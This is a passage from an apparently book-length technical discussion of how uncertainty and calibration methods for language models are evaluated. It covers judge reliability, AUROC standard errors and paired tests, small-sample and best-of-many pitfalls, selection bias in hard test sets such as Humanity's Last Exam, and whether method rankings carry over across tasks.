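Human labels also depend on the reference answers. Santilli and colleagues told their annotators to decide only whether the two answers meant the same, without using their own knowledge. Ielanskyi and colleagues examined the 15 trivia answers on which their language-model judges disagreed most, and found obvious faults in the question or the reference for most of them. One question asked what kodkods, margays and caracals are types of, and the reference was "(Wild) at", apparently a garbled "wild cat". Another asked who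 became prime minister of Canada "in November last year", without saying which year. Such questions penalize a model for being sure of the right answer, as do the mislabelled images behind some image classifiers' most confident errors. Looking for these questions among the answers on which judges disagree takes little effort.

The larger problem is that labelling answers by hand takes a lot of work. Ilia and Aziz had the resources to label only 100 answers for each model and question set, and to have a second person label only two of the 12 sets. Zhu and colleagues labelled about 2% of their predictions. Ilia and Aziz point out that samples of this size are large enough to distinguish a good judge from a very poor one. However, sampling error makes them too small to rank uncertainty methods of similar quality. A sensible compromise is to label a few hundred answers by hand, use them to choose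 and check several automated judges, and let those judges label the rest.

### Whether correctness is the right standard

Chen and colleagues see a problem with using correctness as a substitute for a model's true uncertainty, because the correctness of open-ended answers is itself uncertain. They compare this to calibrating a spring scale with a rubber band, and they consider it circular to use one language model to judge another.

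The criticism is justified for judges that nobody has checked, but it goes too far when applied to correctness itself. Researchers can measure a judge's mistakes by comparing its labels and rankings with those of people, whereas they can't measure a model's true uncertainty. A language-model judge also has an easier task than the model it judges, because it is given the reference answer and only has to compare two texts, which it can do well even if it couldn't have answered the question itself.

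Chen and colleagues also want to keep using correctness. They consider the objection that an uncertainty score should reflect what the model believes, so high confidence in a firmly held false belief is accurate. They reply that such a score may be useful for research but doesn't protect anyone who relies on the answer. To make correctness labels more reliable, they propose requiring uncertainty methods to succeed first on code and mathematics, where a program can check the result. For longer answers, researchers would split the text into single claims and check each against search engines, databases or other outside sources. This suits a medical answer that states a dose, which is either safe or not. It works less well when the fault is an omission, because there is no claim to check.

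*MCQA-Eval* (2025) does not use a judge. It takes the options from multiple-choice tests, which are already labeled correct or wrong, and measures a model's confidence in each option as if the model had written it. The labels are as reliable as the test's answer key, but the model might never have given those answers itself. The approach also works only for methods that score a particular answer, not for those that score the question.

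Correctness is the wrong test for some uncertainty methods because they are designed to measure something else. Liang and colleagues list three other targets: whether a source text supports the answer, whether the question is too vague to have one answer, and whether a model's different signals of uncertainty agree. Kang and colleagues point out that testing against correctness mainly rewards methods for detecting gaps in the model's knowledge. A method designed to detect vague questions could do so well but still get a poor AUROC if the model's answers usually fit the intended meaning. A fairer test would use questions labeled as vague or clear, though people would have to agree on those labels too.

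## Judging by eye and on small samples

Labelling hundreds of answers takes time, so researchers often test an uncertainty method on fewer. Some look at a handful of cases and judge whether the uncertainty seems reasonable. Others compute a proper measure, but from so few predictions that the top method can rank first by chance.

### Looking at a few cases

A medical-imaging paper may show a brain scan, the model's outline of a tumour and an *uncertainty map*, in which each pixel's colour shows how unsure the model is about that pixel. Readers judge whether the map looks sensible, for example by checking that the model is unsure along a blurred edge. For a language model, they look at a few answers and their uncertainty scores.

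In *Trustworthy clinical AI solutions*, Lambert, Forbes and colleagues (2022) sorted 130 medical-imaging papers from 2015 to mid-2022 by how they evaluated uncertainty. The largest group, with 44 papers or about a third, was "qualitative assessment". Another 29 papers withheld uncertain predictions and measured performance on the rest, and 22 measured calibration. Some of the 44 judged uncertainty by its benefit to a later task, so the share that judged it only by eye was probably smaller.

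These figures are old, and a newer count is hard to find. Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2023) cover 301 papers in *A review of uncertainty quantification in medical image analysis* but give no comparable share. They recommend visual inspection for exploring and communicating uncertainty, alongside numerical measures.

### The argument for inspection

The case for judging a method by eye depends on four claims:

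- A good method is uncertain about the predictions that are likely to be wrong.
- Those are the cases that look hard to a person.
- The cases on show are typical of the rest.
- The viewer judges them as someone would who did not know the right answers.

The first claim is the usual standard for uncertainty, but the others are much less safe.

People and models find different things hard. A person reading a question in the recommendation study would not guess that the order of the items made the model's answer unreliable. Disagreement between experts is also an imperfect guide to uncertainty. Lambert and colleagues point out that radiologists may outline the same tumour differently more because of their experience and drawing habits than because of real uncertainty about the tumour.

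*Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) presents a small model of the same name that reads a question and a language model's answer and estimates the probability that the answer is correct. Its AUROC was 0.863, compared with 0.649 for a method that combined answer length with the answering model's stated confidence. Words such as "maybe" and "I think" make an answer look doubtful, but removing them from every answer changed Pinocchio's AUROC by less than 0.002, and adding them lowered it by less than 0.02. Someone judging by eye who expected high uncertainty on hedged answers could therefore reject a good method.

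It's also easy to make a convincing uncertainty map. Edges are hard for anyone to place, so a program that marked every pixel near the edge of the model's outline would produce sensible-looking maps without measuring uncertainty. If the model missed a tumour completely, there would be no outline near it, so the map wouldn't mark the tumour as uncertain.

The choice of examples also matters. Suppose a paper shows two predictions that are certain and correct and two that are uncertain and wrong. Report A contains 60 of the first kind and 14 of the second. But a score that marked 34 of the 100 predictions, chosen at random, as uncertain would give about 53 and 7, which is also enough for the same figure. Selecting the examples at random removes this problem, but if one case in ten looked wrong, a random sample of ten would still include none of them 35% of the time.

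Finally, a viewer who knows the right answer judges a model's uncertainty with hindsight. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question whose answer is "December 15, 2022", where a model gave the right day and month but the year 2021. Anyone who knows the answer will expect uncertainty about the year, but without that knowledge the year looks no more doubtful than the day. Hindsight can also make good scores look bad, because a prediction that deserved low uncertainty may still be wrong.

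Asking viewers to rate how doubtful each case looks before they see the right answer or the model's score would reduce hindsight bias. The experiment would be fairer, but it would still measure agreement with human doubt.

### What inspection does well

Inspecting individual cases is much better for finding faults in a test than for ranking methods. Wrong labels are the clearest example of such faults, though the researchers who found mislabelled images and garbled trivia questions first used a numerical measure to choose which cases to inspect.

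Inspection can also reveal faults in the software or its inputs. One of the methods that Pawar and colleagues tested, *TopK*, adds the entropy of the model's most likely candidates for each piece of text to the variation in confidence between ten sampled answers. GPT-5.4's interface returned only one candidate for each piece, so the entropy was always zero. Even so, TopK had the highest AUROC of 13 methods on a set of finance and law questions, 0.721. Pawar and colleagues noticed and reported the problem, which nobody could have found from the AUROC but anyone could see by glancing at the raw numbers.

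Their results for *semantic entropy*, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning, are a similar case. On summaries of financial texts, its AUROC was 0.504, with a 95% interval from 0.50 to 0.51. The interval is narrow, even though there were only 171 summaries, because the method gave almost every summary the same score. For 99% of the wrong summaries, all the samples had the same meaning and the entropy was zero.

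Averages hide some kinds of error. Among 1,953 answers, Pinocchio gave 48 wrong ones a probability above 0.9 and 68 correct ones a probability below 0.1. Hayes and colleagues examined both groups and found that the confident mistakes clustered in questions about images, where an answer could sound plausible but be wrong about the picture. Many of the correct answers with low probabilities were very short or in an unusual format. A developer can use these findings, unlike the AUROC of 0.863, to choose new training examples.

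### How precisely a test measures AUROC

A computed measure avoids the viewer's biases, but it still varies with which cases happen to be in the test set. The *standard error* is the typical size of this variation. About 95% of the time, the true value lies within two standard errors of the measured one.

For AUROC, the usual quick estimate is the Hanley–McNeil approximation, from 1982. If A is the AUROC, n the number of correct predictions and m the number of wrong ones,

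SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (m − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] ÷ (nm),

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). Q₁ estimates the chance that two random correct predictions both have higher confidence than one random wrong one. Q₂ estimates the chance that one random correct prediction has higher confidence than two random wrong ones. For the running example, with an AUROC of 0.74, this gives

SE² = (0.192 + 79 × 0.0397 + 19 × 0.0818) ÷ 1,600 = 0.00305,

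so the standard error is 0.055. The table shows how it changes with the size of the test.

| Correct | Wrong | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 0.127 | 0.49 to 0.99 |
| 80 | 20 | 0.055 | 0.63 to 0.85 |
| 980 | 20 | 0.046 | 0.65 to 0.83 |
| 800 | 200 | 0.017 | 0.71 to 0.77 |

With 20 predictions, the interval includes 0.5, so the test can't rule out that the score is no better than guessing. In the third row, adding 900 correct predictions barely improves the estimate, because there are still only 20 wrong ones to compare them with. A large test set can therefore still give an imprecise estimate when the model is very accurate.

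The same problem arises when a model is nearly always wrong. Hayes and colleagues tested several methods on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, using 100 questions from each of seven collections. The model got only two of the short factual questions right. On these questions, SPUQ, a method that varies the prompt and measures how much the answers change, had an AUROC of 0.827, compared with 0.791 for Pinocchio. Two correct and 98 wrong answers make 196 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, so SPUQ's lead is seven pairs. If Pinocchio had ranked one of the two correct answers seven places higher, the methods would have tied. A lead this small may be due to chance, though Hayes and colleagues suggest that SPUQ does well here because the answers are short. On all 700 questions together, Pinocchio led the best rival by 0.237, which is far too much to be due to chance.

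The paper also reports Pinocchio's AUROC separately for 20 benchmarks, with 58 to 125 answers each and no intervals. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, the AUROC was 0.630. The published accuracy implies that only eight of the 66 answers were wrong, and the Hanley–McNeil formula gives an interval from about 0.44 to 0.82. Because this interval includes 0.5, which is chance level, the result doesn't support the paper's statement that Pinocchio recognises correct answers on every benchmark.

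### Comparing two methods on the same items

The Hanley–McNeil formula assumes a particular shape for the distribution of the scores. *DeLong's method*, from 1988, uses the data instead. For each prediction, it calculates the share of that prediction's pairs that are in the right order, counting ties as half.

| Group in the running example | Share for each correct prediction | Share for each wrong prediction |
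|---|---|---|
| Most certain (60 correct, 6 wrong) | 0.85 | 0.375 |
| Middle (12 correct, 6 wrong) | 0.55 | 0.825 |
| Least certain (8 correct, 8 wrong) | 0.20 | 0.95 |

Weighted by group size, both columns average 0.74. DeLong's method computes the squared standard error by dividing the variance of the shares among the correct predictions by the number of correct predictions, doing the same for the wrong ones, and adding the two results. Here that is 0.0006 + 0.0031, which gives a standard error of 0.061. The 20 wrong predictions account for 85% of the squared standard error.

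The method is mainly used to compare two AUROCs. If both scores rank the same predictions, their errors are related, because a test set with unusually misleading mistakes will lower both AUROCs. DeLong's test measures how far the two sets of shares rise and fall together and subtracts this common part. Suppose each AUROC has a standard error of 0.055. The difference between them would have a standard error of 0.078 if the methods were tested on separate questions, but 0.035 if they were tested on the same questions and their errors had a correlation of 0.8. A gap of 0.08 would be weak evidence of a real difference in the first case and fairly strong evidence in the second.

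The *paired bootstrap* does the same job by simulation. It draws 1,000 questions at random from a test of 1,000, allowing repeats, and computes both AUROCs on that draw. The spread of the differences over many draws shows how much the gap depends on the choice of questions. If several models answered each question, drawing whole questions with all their answers is safer, since answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together.

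Gabriel and Wang (2026) used this test well in *The First Token Knows*. They proposed a confidence score based on the entropy of the model's probabilities for the first meaningful piece of an answer, where low entropy means high confidence. This score needs only one answer per question, while the main alternative, semantic agreement, samples ten more and counts how many have the same meaning as the first. Gabriel and Wang tested both methods on the same 1,000 questions from each of two collections, with three models.

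| Questions | Model | First piece | Semantic agreement | Gap | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Llama | 0.887 | 0.874 | 0.013 | 0.082 |
| PopQA | Mistral | 0.842 | 0.775 | 0.067 | < 0.001 |
| PopQA | Qwen | 0.895 | 0.867 | 0.028 | 0.008 |
| TriviaQA | Llama | 0.794 | 0.778 | 0.016 | 0.105 |
| TriviaQA | Mistral | 0.727 | 0.724 | 0.003 | 0.416 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen | 0.772 | 0.741 | 0.031 | 0.014 |

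The *p* column shows roughly how often semantic agreement did at least as well as the new score in the resampled tests. The new score is ahead in all six rows, but only three of the gaps have a *p* below the usual limit of 0.05. Gabriel and Wang conclude that the new score matches semantic agreement. That is a fair reading, and the result is still useful because the new score needs about an eleventh of the computation. The other three gaps may be real but too small to confirm with 1,000 questions. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of questions, so halving them would take 4,000 questions.

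### Thirty questions and two winners

Pawar and colleagues' study includes 30 long questions about company reports and the EU's AI law. Each question has several parts, the last of which is deliberately unanswerable. Some of the 13 methods need training, so the researchers split the questions into five groups of six, trained on four groups and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every group. One can summarise the results by averaging the five groups' AUROCs or by computing a single AUROC from all 30 scores.

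| Method | Average of five groups | Pooled | Pooled, new answers from the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated Hybrid | 0.731 | 0.688 | 0.521 |
| CoCoA SP | 0.683 | 0.728 | 0.771 |

*Gated Hybrid* uses semantic entropy when the sampled answers differ in meaning, and a trained classifier when they agree. *CoCoA SP* needs no training and multiplies an answer's improbability by how much it differs from the other samples. *Gated Hybrid* ranks first of the 13 methods by the average, and *CoCoA SP* ranks first by pooling.

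Both calculations are valid. The published figures are consistent with 14 correct and 16 wrong answers, which gives 224 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Averaging uses only about 45 of these pairs because it never compares questions from different groups. Pooling uses all 224, but it also compares scores from classifiers trained on different data, which may not be on the same scale. CoCoA SP's pooled lead of 0.040 amounts to nine pairs, and the interval for its pooled score runs from 0.53 to 0.92.

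The last column, where the same model answers the questions again, is stronger evidence that the ranking is unreliable. Gated Hybrid falls almost to the level of guessing there.

On the other six datasets, which have 154 to 200 questions each, both calculations put the same type of method first, but the top method's interval always overlaps that of at least one other method. For example, on the finance and law questions answered by GPT-4.1-mini, the best method had a pooled AUROC of 0.746 (0.67 to 0.82) and TopK had 0.735 (0.66 to 0.81). Methods with overlapping intervals may still differ in quality, because the intervals don't account for both methods having scored the same questions. A paired test would be a better check, but Pawar and colleagues only tested whether each method's scores differ between correct and wrong answers.

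### Reporting the best of many

Trying many methods makes the small-sample problem worse. Suppose 13 methods all have a true AUROC of 0.74, and a researcher tests them on 80 correct and 20 wrong predictions. If the errors in their estimated AUROCs were unrelated, the best method would score about 0.83 on average. If those errors had a correlation of 0.8, as they might because the methods are tested on the same questions, it would score about 0.78. Either way, the winner would look better than it is, and a new test would probably have a different winner.

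Statistical tests have the same weakness. Pawar and colleagues report results for twelve methods on the 30 long questions, and only CoCoA SP separates correct from wrong answers with a p below 0.05 (0.036). If all twelve methods were useless and the tests were independent, at least one would produce such a result 46% of the time. These tests are related, so the true figure is lower, but one success out of twelve is still weak evidence. The researchers call their tests exploratory for this reason. The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 limit by the number of comparisons. For Gabriel and Wang's six comparisons with semantic agreement, the limit becomes 0.0083, and two of the three significant gaps remain significant.

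Trying several settings gives a researcher more chances to find a good result. Pawar and colleagues tried 15 combinations of two settings for their *Stacked* methods, which train a classifier on several kinds of uncertainty at once. The average AUROC ranged from 0.731 to 0.748 on the finance and law questions, but from 0.485 to 0.624 on the 30 long ones. Reporting only the best combination would raise the reported AUROC slightly on the larger set but a great deal on the smaller one. Choosing a cut-off after seeing the results has the same effect.

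The direction of a score is a less obvious choice. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested 16 methods for detecting false answers on 17 datasets and four models. Around 50 of the more than 500 AUROC values in their main table lie between 50% and 53%, but none is below 50%. With so many values close to guessing, chance alone should have put some below. The direction of each score may have been set after the labels were known, which would turn 45% into 55%. With 80 correct and 20 wrong predictions, setting the direction this way would give a useless score an average AUROC of about 56%.

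*OpenHalDet* also reports a small lead. On the smallest Llama model, methods that use the model's output probabilities have the highest average, 66.5%, ahead of those that use only its text (66.1%) and those that use its internal states (65.9%). The experiments used a single random seed, and the table has no intervals, so this order could easily change in a second run. The wider finding, that no type of method leads on every task and model, is more credible because some of the gaps are large, though some of the changes in order across tasks and models would be expected by chance.

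Pawar and colleagues examine the same pattern more carefully, counting how often each type of method comes first in 26 combinations of dataset and model, and how far it falls short when it doesn't. The Stacked methods come first or tie in 11 combinations and are within 0.05 of the best in 20. These figures use the best of three Stacked versions for each combination, which gives Stacked more chances to win than TopK, which has only one version. The three versions usually have similar scores, so the advantage is probably small. A user would still have to pick one version in advance, and the fairest test of that choice would be a new set of questions.

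## Test sets made of hard examples

A very accurate model makes few errors, so measuring its AUROC precisely takes many questions. Harder questions produce more errors, so the test can be shorter. For an AUROC of 0.74, a 100-question test has a standard error of about 0.105 if the model answers 96% of the questions correctly, and 0.050 if it answers half correctly. At 96% accuracy, the test would need about 450 questions to reach a standard error of 0.050.

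Hard questions also test whether a model says so or gives low confidence when it doesn't know the answer, as it should. Easy questions rarely test this. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) includes questions such as how many paired tendons a certain small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports.

Researchers often build test sets of hard examples by keeping the questions that existing models got wrong. This is a problem because the choice of questions then depends on the outcome that the test is supposed to measure.

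### Keeping only the failures

Suppose the model in the running example is perfectly calibrated, with confidence of 0.91, 0.67 and 0.50 in its three groups. The 20 wrong predictions are spread over the groups as 6, 6 and 8, so their average confidence is

(6 × 0.91 + 6 × 0.67 + 8 × 0.50) ÷ 20 = 0.67.

| Test set | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
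| All predictions | 100 | 80% | 80% | 0 points |
| Only the wrong ones | 20 | 67% | 0% | 67 points |
| Only the correct ones | 80 | 83% | 100% | −17 points |

A calibrated model looks 67 points overconfident when it is tested only on examples it got wrong, because the test set leaves out its correct predictions. For example, predictions made with 91% confidence should be wrong 9% of the time, and the test set includes only that 9%.

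Selecting hard examples can also rank a worse method above a better one. A method that gave every prediction a confidence of 10% would be only 10 points overconfident on the 20 failures, far less than the calibrated method. On all 100 predictions, its confidence would be 70 points too low and couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Real test sets are less extreme than this, because a model may answer differently on a second attempt and researchers also test models that weren't used to select the examples. Both reduce the distortion but may not remove it.

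### The hard-easy effect in people

Psychologists have argued about the same problem in people, who tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. This pattern is called the *hard-easy effect*. The last two rows of the table show it even though the confidence behind them is perfectly calibrated, so the pattern alone doesn't prove that anyone's confidence is biased.

Gigerenzer and colleagues argued in 1991 that much of people's measured overconfidence came from the choice of questions. Quiz writers like questions with surprising answers, such as whether Rome or New York is further north. Climate is usually a good clue to latitude, so someone who trusts it can be justifiably confident about most pairs of cities, but will be confident and wrong about this one, because Rome is further north. When the researchers drew pairs of German cities at random and asked which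 was larger, the overconfidence nearly disappeared.

Juslin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2000 after reviewing many earlier experiments, and they also blamed statistical artefacts. Overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy, so if bad luck lowers the measured accuracy on some questions, those questions look harder and overconfidence on them looks larger. On two-option questions, confidence also can't sensibly go below 50% or above 100%, which leaves little room to be underconfident on the hardest questions or overconfident on the easiest.

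Random sampling reduces overconfidence but doesn't always remove it. In 1999, Klayman and colleagues drew questions at random from many topics and still found some overconfidence. The amount varied by topic, and it was much larger when people had to give a range that they were 90% sure contained the answer. Selection therefore explains a good part of the older findings, but not all of them.

### The same effect in language models

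Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested eleven models for the hard-easy effect, all released in 2024, 2025 or shortly before. Across all question sets, average confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%. The models were overconfident on hard logic puzzles from law-school entrance tests, and most were underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

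Those question sets differ in much more than difficulty, so the researchers built another, *LifeEval*. Each question gives a person's sex and minimum age and asks the model to guess the age at death. The model also gives a probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official US life tables give the actual probability, so researchers can check the model's estimate without knowing whether the guess was right, and a question's difficulty doesn't depend on whether any model failed it.

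| Margin allowed | Average confidence | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

This evidence is much better than that from the older experiments, because neither surprising questions nor bad luck in the scoring can produce the pattern. Michael and colleagues favour the explanation that confidence is a noisy signal that changes less with difficulty than accuracy does.

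Models differ in how much their confidence falls as questions get harder. The researchers calculated how fast each model's overconfidence grows with difficulty. A rate of 0 means that confidence falls as fast as accuracy, and 1 means that confidence doesn't change with difficulty. The rate was 0.996 for the older Claude Haiku 3 and 0.053 for DeepSeek-R1. The five models that reason step by step averaged 0.17, and the other six averaged 0.73. On LifeEval, the reasoning models weren't overconfident on average, since their confidence was 53.5% and they scored 54.2%.

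Michael and colleagues conclude that the overconfidence they found comes partly from including hard items, but that models also have gaps in their knowledge that they fail to detect. The first conclusion is well supported, because the 9-point average depends on the mix of question sets, and more easy science questions would have lowered it. The study doesn't settle the second, since measuring how much overconfidence remains in ordinary use would require a random sample of the questions people really ask.

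### How Humanity's Last Exam chose its questions

Humanity's Last Exam is the best-known test built from questions that models got wrong. Nearly 1,000 experts wrote questions for it, attracted by a prize fund of $500,000. Before submitting a question, they had to try it on leading models of the time: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus o1-mini and o1-preview if the question had no image. A question with a short exact answer qualified only if every model failed. A multiple-choice question could still qualify if one model answered it correctly, to allow for lucky guesses.

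Authors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to human reviewers, who reduced them to the final 2,500. If a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged the author to change the question, for example by adding more options.

The researchers measured confidence by telling each model to write an explanation, an answer and a confidence score between 0% and 100%. Another model, o3-mini, judged the answers and extracted the scores. It was told to record 100% if a response gave no confidence score, which can only make a model look more overconfident.

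In the first results, from early 2025, GPT-4o answered 2.7% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 89 percentage points. (This calibration error is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy.) o1 answered 8.0% correctly, with an error of 83 points. Phan and colleagues took these figures as a sign that models give wrong answers confidently when they should recognise their limits.

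Both models had taken part in the screening, so selection explains some of this error, but it can't explain all of it. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that o1's average confidence on the test was 93%. If o1 had been calibrated over the 70,000 attempts and 93% confident in each, it would have failed about 4,900, far fewer than the 13,000 that got through. Even if its confidence had varied, a calibrated model could have averaged at most 81% on those 13,000 failures. Applying this limit to the test assumes that the reviewers did not favour questions on which o1 was especially confident.

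### Lower confidence or better confidence

Calibration error on a very hard test mostly measures how high a model's confidence is overall. For o1, average confidence minus accuracy is 85 points, close to its calibration error of 83. For o3, a later model, the difference is 35 and the calibration error is 34. A model could therefore get a low calibration error by giving low confidence to every answer.

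Han and colleagues checked whether o3's improvement was of this kind by replacing each model's confidence with a random number between 0 and 100. With random confidence, o3's calibration error was 36, hardly worse than with its own, and o1's fell from 83 to 45. They also saw no strong relation between o3's confidence and its accuracy on the test.

They then ran the same models with the same prompt on GSM8K, a collection of simple mathematics problems.

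| Model | Confidence, hard test | Calibration error, hard test | Confidence, easy test | Calibration error, easy test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 93% | 83 | 100% | 4 |
| o3-mini | 96% | 80 | 100% | 4 |
| o4-mini | 77% | 57 | 99% | 3 |
| o3 | 55% | 34 | 84% | 24 |

All four models were right on 96–97% of the easy problems. o3 had the lowest calibration error on the hard test and by far the highest on the easy one. Someone who tested only on hard problems would have chosen the model that most understates its confidence on simple arithmetic. The easy result also changed with the prompt. When Han and colleagues asked for an explanation of the confidence score, o3's average confidence rose to 90% and its calibration error fell to 9, although o3 didn't give the explanation.

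Accuracy has since risen a lot. Claude Fable 5 got 55.5% of the text-only questions right on Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard*, which has no calibration figures. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard reports both accuracy and calibration, and Wikiwand's *Humanity's Last Exam* page lists some of the models by name as of May 2026. The last column below shows the approximate calibration error of a model that got the same answers right but always stated 100% confidence.

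| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error at constant 100% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 | 97 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 54 |
| Second place at Scale Labs | 46.5% | 20 | 54 |
| First place at Scale Labs | 54.8% | 39 | 45 |

Calibration error has fallen by 50 points from GPT-4o to the current leader. The rise in accuracy alone would account for all of that, since the error at constant 100% confidence fell by 52 points. The leader's error is still only 6 points below what it would be if the model were always certain, and the gap for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is even smaller. The model in second place has an error of 20, where constant certainty would give 54, so its confidence must be far lower on average. Calibration error can't show whether that confidence is lower on the questions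 it gets wrong than on those it gets right, and the leaderboard doesn't report AUROC, which would.

### Models that took no part in the screening

Defenders of the test can reply that none of these newer models helped to choose the questions, which is a good reply if the models make unrelated mistakes. Suppose a second model, with the same accuracy in each group as the first, screens the 100 questions of the running example. It gets 6, 6 and 8 questions wrong in the three groups, and the test keeps those 20. The first model's average confidence on them is 67%, but its accuracy depends on how many mistakes the two models share.

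| Mistakes in common | First model's accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Only by coincidence | 67% | 0 points |
| Shared cause for half the questions | 34% | 34 points |
| Shared cause for all of them | 0% | 67 points |

In the first row, screening makes the test harder but leaves the model calibrated, because its confidence already reflects the extra difficulty. The distortion appears when something causes both models to make mistakes without lowering their confidence. A common misconception can do this, because language models are trained on much of the same text. A question that looks like a familiar one but differs in a detail can also do this, and people who win prizes for writing questions that models get wrong have an incentive to write such questions.

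The first results suggest that failures were widely shared. Grok 2 and DeepSeek-R1 were not among the screening models, yet they scored only 3.0% and 8.5%, about the same as the models that were. Their calibration errors of 87 and 73 were also in a similar range. These figures don't show whether the questions are too hard for any model of that generation, in which case high confidence is a real fault, or are the ones where the same clue misleads different models.

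The original screening probably has less influence with models that now get about half the questions right, but that influence could return. In September 2026, Scale Labs announced a new version of *HLE-Rolling*, an edition of the test that its organisers update continually, in which harder questions from a private set replaced some easy ones. If "easy" means that current models answer them correctly, then the questions in this version were also screened using current models.

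### When the answer key is wrong

Choosing questions that models fail also selects faulty questions. If the reference answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, and the question passes the screening. Suppose that 5 of every 100 submitted questions have a wrong reference answer, and that the models are marked wrong on all 5 and on 14 of the other 95. Then 19 questions pass, and screening has raised the share of faulty questions from 5% to 26% (5 of 19).

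Human review was not strict enough to prevent this, because reviewers did not have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. After later corrections and two audits, Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers. The current top-scoring model misses about 45% of the questions, so disputed answers could make up a third of its recorded mistakes.

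In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts check all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 as they stood, revised 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect scoring. The table gives results for text-only questions, and "revised" there means that the problem or the answer changed.

| Model | Accuracy, all | Calibration error, all | Accuracy, revised | Calibration error, revised |
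|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% → 48% | 56 → 49 | 19% → 49% | 74 → 45 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% → 43% | 45 → 36 | 14% → 52% | 63 → 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% → 47% | 40 → 32 | 20% → 50% | 59 → 27 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% → 36% | 56 → 46 | 8% → 47% | 70 → 28 |

Errors in the answer key therefore caused part of the apparent overconfidence. On the full set, calibration error fell by about as many points as accuracy rose, as expected if the models' confidence stayed much the same and more of their answers counted as correct. However, most of the calibration error remained after the correction. Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 56 to 49, and it was still 45 on the revised questions.

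The correction may also slightly inflate the models' scores. Zhai and colleagues used models to help find faults, and a question that several strong models failed could prompt another expert check. A wrong reference answer that matched the models' answers was less likely to be noticed. Models also suggested repairs, although experts made the final decisions. After correction, GPT-5.2 was right on 52% of the revised questions, while its published scores imply about 40% on the rest. Possible reasons are that the repairs leaned towards the models' answers and that the rest still includes the uncertain questions, many of which may be faulty.

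The models' confidence was only a weak sign that a problem was faulty. When the experts repaired the badly stated problems, average confidence on them rose by 2 to 11 points, depending on the model. Even before the repair, confidence was far higher than the models' scores on these problems.

### A narrow or wide range of difficulty

AUROC also depends on the choice of questions. As with the combined recommendation datasets, a method can raise its AUROC just by giving easy questions higher confidence than hard ones, but this helps less when the questions vary little in difficulty. Suppose the three groups in the running example are three levels of difficulty, and the model gives all predictions within a group the same confidence.

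| Test set | Correct | Wrong | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original 100 predictions | 80 | 20 | 0.74 |
| Without the 66 easiest | 20 | 14 | 0.59 |
| With 100 very easy questions added | 179 | 21 | 0.85 |

In the last row, the model gives the new questions a confidence of 0.99 and gets one wrong. Its scores for the original 100 predictions are the same in all three tests. On the enlarged test, even a score that only distinguished the new questions from the old ones would reach 0.75, although it couldn't separate any of the original predictions from each other.

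Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, found an example of this in RAGTruth, a collection of answers that models were supposed to base on a supplied text. An answer counts as wrong if any part of it lacks support in that text. For one Llama 2 model, 27% of the shortest fifth of answers were wrong and 85% of the longest fifth. Answer length in tokens had an AUROC of 0.75, better than any of the 46 uncertainty methods they tested on that model. Among answers of similar length, its AUROC averaged between 0.54 and 0.57. If the error rate rises evenly from 27% to 85%, knowing only which fifth an answer belongs to would give an AUROC of about 0.74, so nearly all of the apparent ability to distinguish correct from wrong answers came from the range of lengths.

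Both AUROCs are correct. A user whose answers vary in length as much as these can use length as a warning, and 0.75 is a realistic value for how well that works. The 0.75 is of almost no use to a user who needs only long summaries.

### Whether rankings carry over

If changing the test set shifted every method's AUROC by a similar amount, the best method would stay the best. Agnimo and colleagues tested this by ranking their 46 methods on four tasks with three small models from 2023. The tasks were RAGTruth, short factual questions, long factual answers, and questions about things that don't exist, which a model should decline to answer.

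They compared rankings with *Kendall's tau*, the share of pairs of methods that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share in the opposite order. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| What changes | Kendall's tau | Pairs of methods in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| The task, with the same model | 0.09 to 0.13 | 55–57% |
| The model, on long factual answers | 0.71 | 86% |
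| The model, on short factual questions | 0.66 | 83% |
| The model, on RAGTruth | 0.34 | 67% |
| The model, on things that don't exist | 0.30 | 65% |

A method that beat another on one task was thus barely more likely than chance to beat it on a different task. Rankings carried over between models much more reliably, at least on factual questions. The tasks differ in what counts as an error as well as in difficulty, so the study doesn't show how much difficulty alone would change the rankings. All three models are small and old, and larger models might behave differently.

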